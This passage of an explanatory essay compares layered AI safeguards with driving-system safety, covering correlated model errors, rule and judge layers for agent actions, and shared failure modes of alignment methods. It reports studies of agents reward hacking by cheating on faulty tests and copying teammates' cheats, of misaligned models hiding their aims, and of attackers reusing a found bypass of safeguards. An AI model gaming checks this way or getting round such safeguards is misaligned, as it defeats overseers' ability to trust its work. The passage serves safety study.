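| Kohli, main task | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% right; best single judge 71.8% |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | Better than every single judge |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% right; average judge 92% |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading and small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% right; average judge 78% |

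A higher number of effective votes doesn't guarantee a more accurate panel. The mixed panel had the highest number, but it did slightly worse than the three leading models because its small models were so much weaker. On a second set of cases, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel scored 71% against their 68%.

The average correlation between pairs of models also can't show how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), more than twice the number expected from the correlations between pairs. Voting can't help with those problems because no model has the right answer. However, 17 is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

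Voting can fail even when at least one model has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model did better, at 90.5%, because the models that erred on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A company usually has no answer key for the work its models do in practice. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a way to detect some shared errors without one. For example, a tester asks two models, separately, whether lake A is deeper than lake B and whether it is shallower. If the depths differ, exactly one statement is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum for the number of shared errors. Depending on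 the dataset, the method caught 30% to 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their text answers. It misses cases in which both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

The same study tested the common advice to take the doer and the judge from different model families. In readings of the models' internal activity, using different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. Joint errors also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate judge from the same family can be the better choice.

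### Layers that work differently

The best evidence for layering comes from combining a model with a safeguard that isn't a model. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that review an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. One layer was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the others were language-model judges. The test set included 560 actions that the safeguards should block.

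| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

On their own, the fixed rules performed slightly worse than the second judge, but adding them to the first judge worked much better than adding the second judge. A layer's score on its own can also overstate how much it adds to other layers. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's own misses by about a fifth but caught no additional actions among those that panels of three judges had let through.

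The result depends on the kind of action. Developers had tuned the rules on some of the test cases, and the rules missed 53% of a less familiar set. A layer with that miss rate adds little protection, even if it fails independently of the other layers.

Choosing models that differ from one another also helps, though less. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models generate text by compressing their responses together, since text with shared structure compresses better. Groups of five chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The measure needs no answer key, so a company could use it before it has any record of its models' mistakes.

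A human reviewer may add more independence than another model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from three companies, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But a person who reviews a long run of good AI work can become complacent, as safety drivers do.

### Shared failure modes of alignment methods

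Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, also relies on layers of safeguards. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), current safeguards are all flawed, but layering them can give much stronger protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether the flaws overlap.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three are cheap and fit the way companies already train models. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. In the second, an AI model does the rating. In the third, a weaker supervisor labels the training data for a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, including a sudden jump in capability, a model that learns early in training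 to hide its aims, and tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering finds and adjusts a model's internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to judge answers. Together they cover almost all seven conditions, but nobody had yet shown that debate works in training a highly capable general model.

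The analysis is based on the researchers' judgement, and they describe it as exploratory. They count a condition as a failure mode if it gives a method a non-negligible chance of failing, so two methods can share all their failure modes and still seldom fail together. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, the layers most likely to differ from training methods. The table of methods is therefore closer to the checklist stage of a dependent failure analysis than to an estimate of risk.

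An earlier blog post, *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), argues for stacking many methods. It concedes that a powerful misaligned system might break all of them at once, which would raise the correlation between their failures to 1, but responds that the system wouldn't know exactly which defences it faced. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some safeguards secret, but it is weaker for methods that developers publish, because their papers may end up in a model's training data.

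### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work in teams can also fail in a cascade. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment that makes it possible to separate cascades from common-cause failures. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified.

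When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but in teams 33% cheated in the first round, before any agent had seen a teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. This is a common-cause failure because every agent received the same sentence.

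The cascade began in later rounds, when agents could read their teammates' code. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate test, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Rejecting the cheats didn't contain the failure, because other agents could still read the rejected code.

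Rewording the instructions removes the common cause, but a team also needs a barrier between agents. Vaid suggests testing one such barrier, deleting rejected work from the shared record. Warnings from honest agents helped mainly if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had labelled, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted.

Most of the experiments used copies of one model, so the agents shared a susceptibility to copying cheats as well as a record. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time, so a team of different models might slow the spread of cheating. The spread also varied by task. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, while no agent cheated on a second problem.

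### Where the comparison with driving breaks down

Much of the comparison between AI models and automated driving systems holds. Copies of a model share the same systematic faults, as do the cars in a fleet. Models that learned from similar data can miss the same things, and a model trained on another's output, as Waymo's smaller "student" networks are, can inherit the other model's mistakes.

Someone who wants to misuse a model can keep trying and reuse whatever works, and a capable misaligned model might do the same. Few driving hazards adapt to a safeguard in this way, though satellite spoofing is one that can. An average failure rate gives little reassurance against such an adversary. In Yang's first pair, seven of the 560 dangerous actions got past both the rules and the judge, which is 1.3% if actions occur with the same frequencies as in the test set. For an attacker who has found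 one of those seven and keeps using it, the rate is 100%. Yang didn't test such an attacker and warns against treating the result as protection from one.

An attacker also weakens the earlier p × q limit for a checker that may be free of faults. The attacker can push the doer's failure rate, p, close to 1, which raises the limit to nearly q, the chance that the checker contains a fault. A simple, provable rule is therefore more useful against an attacker than against bad weather, but few harmful uses of language are simple enough for such a rule to cover.

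A language model also has no agreed equivalent of the minimal risk condition. It can refuse, halt, undo its last step or ask a person, and the safest choice depends on the task. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither database. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer, and five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such referrals counted as stopping the action. A referral works only if a reviewer is available and answers correctly. A company whose agents all ask for help in the same hour would face a queue like the one Waymo faced in the San Francisco blackout.
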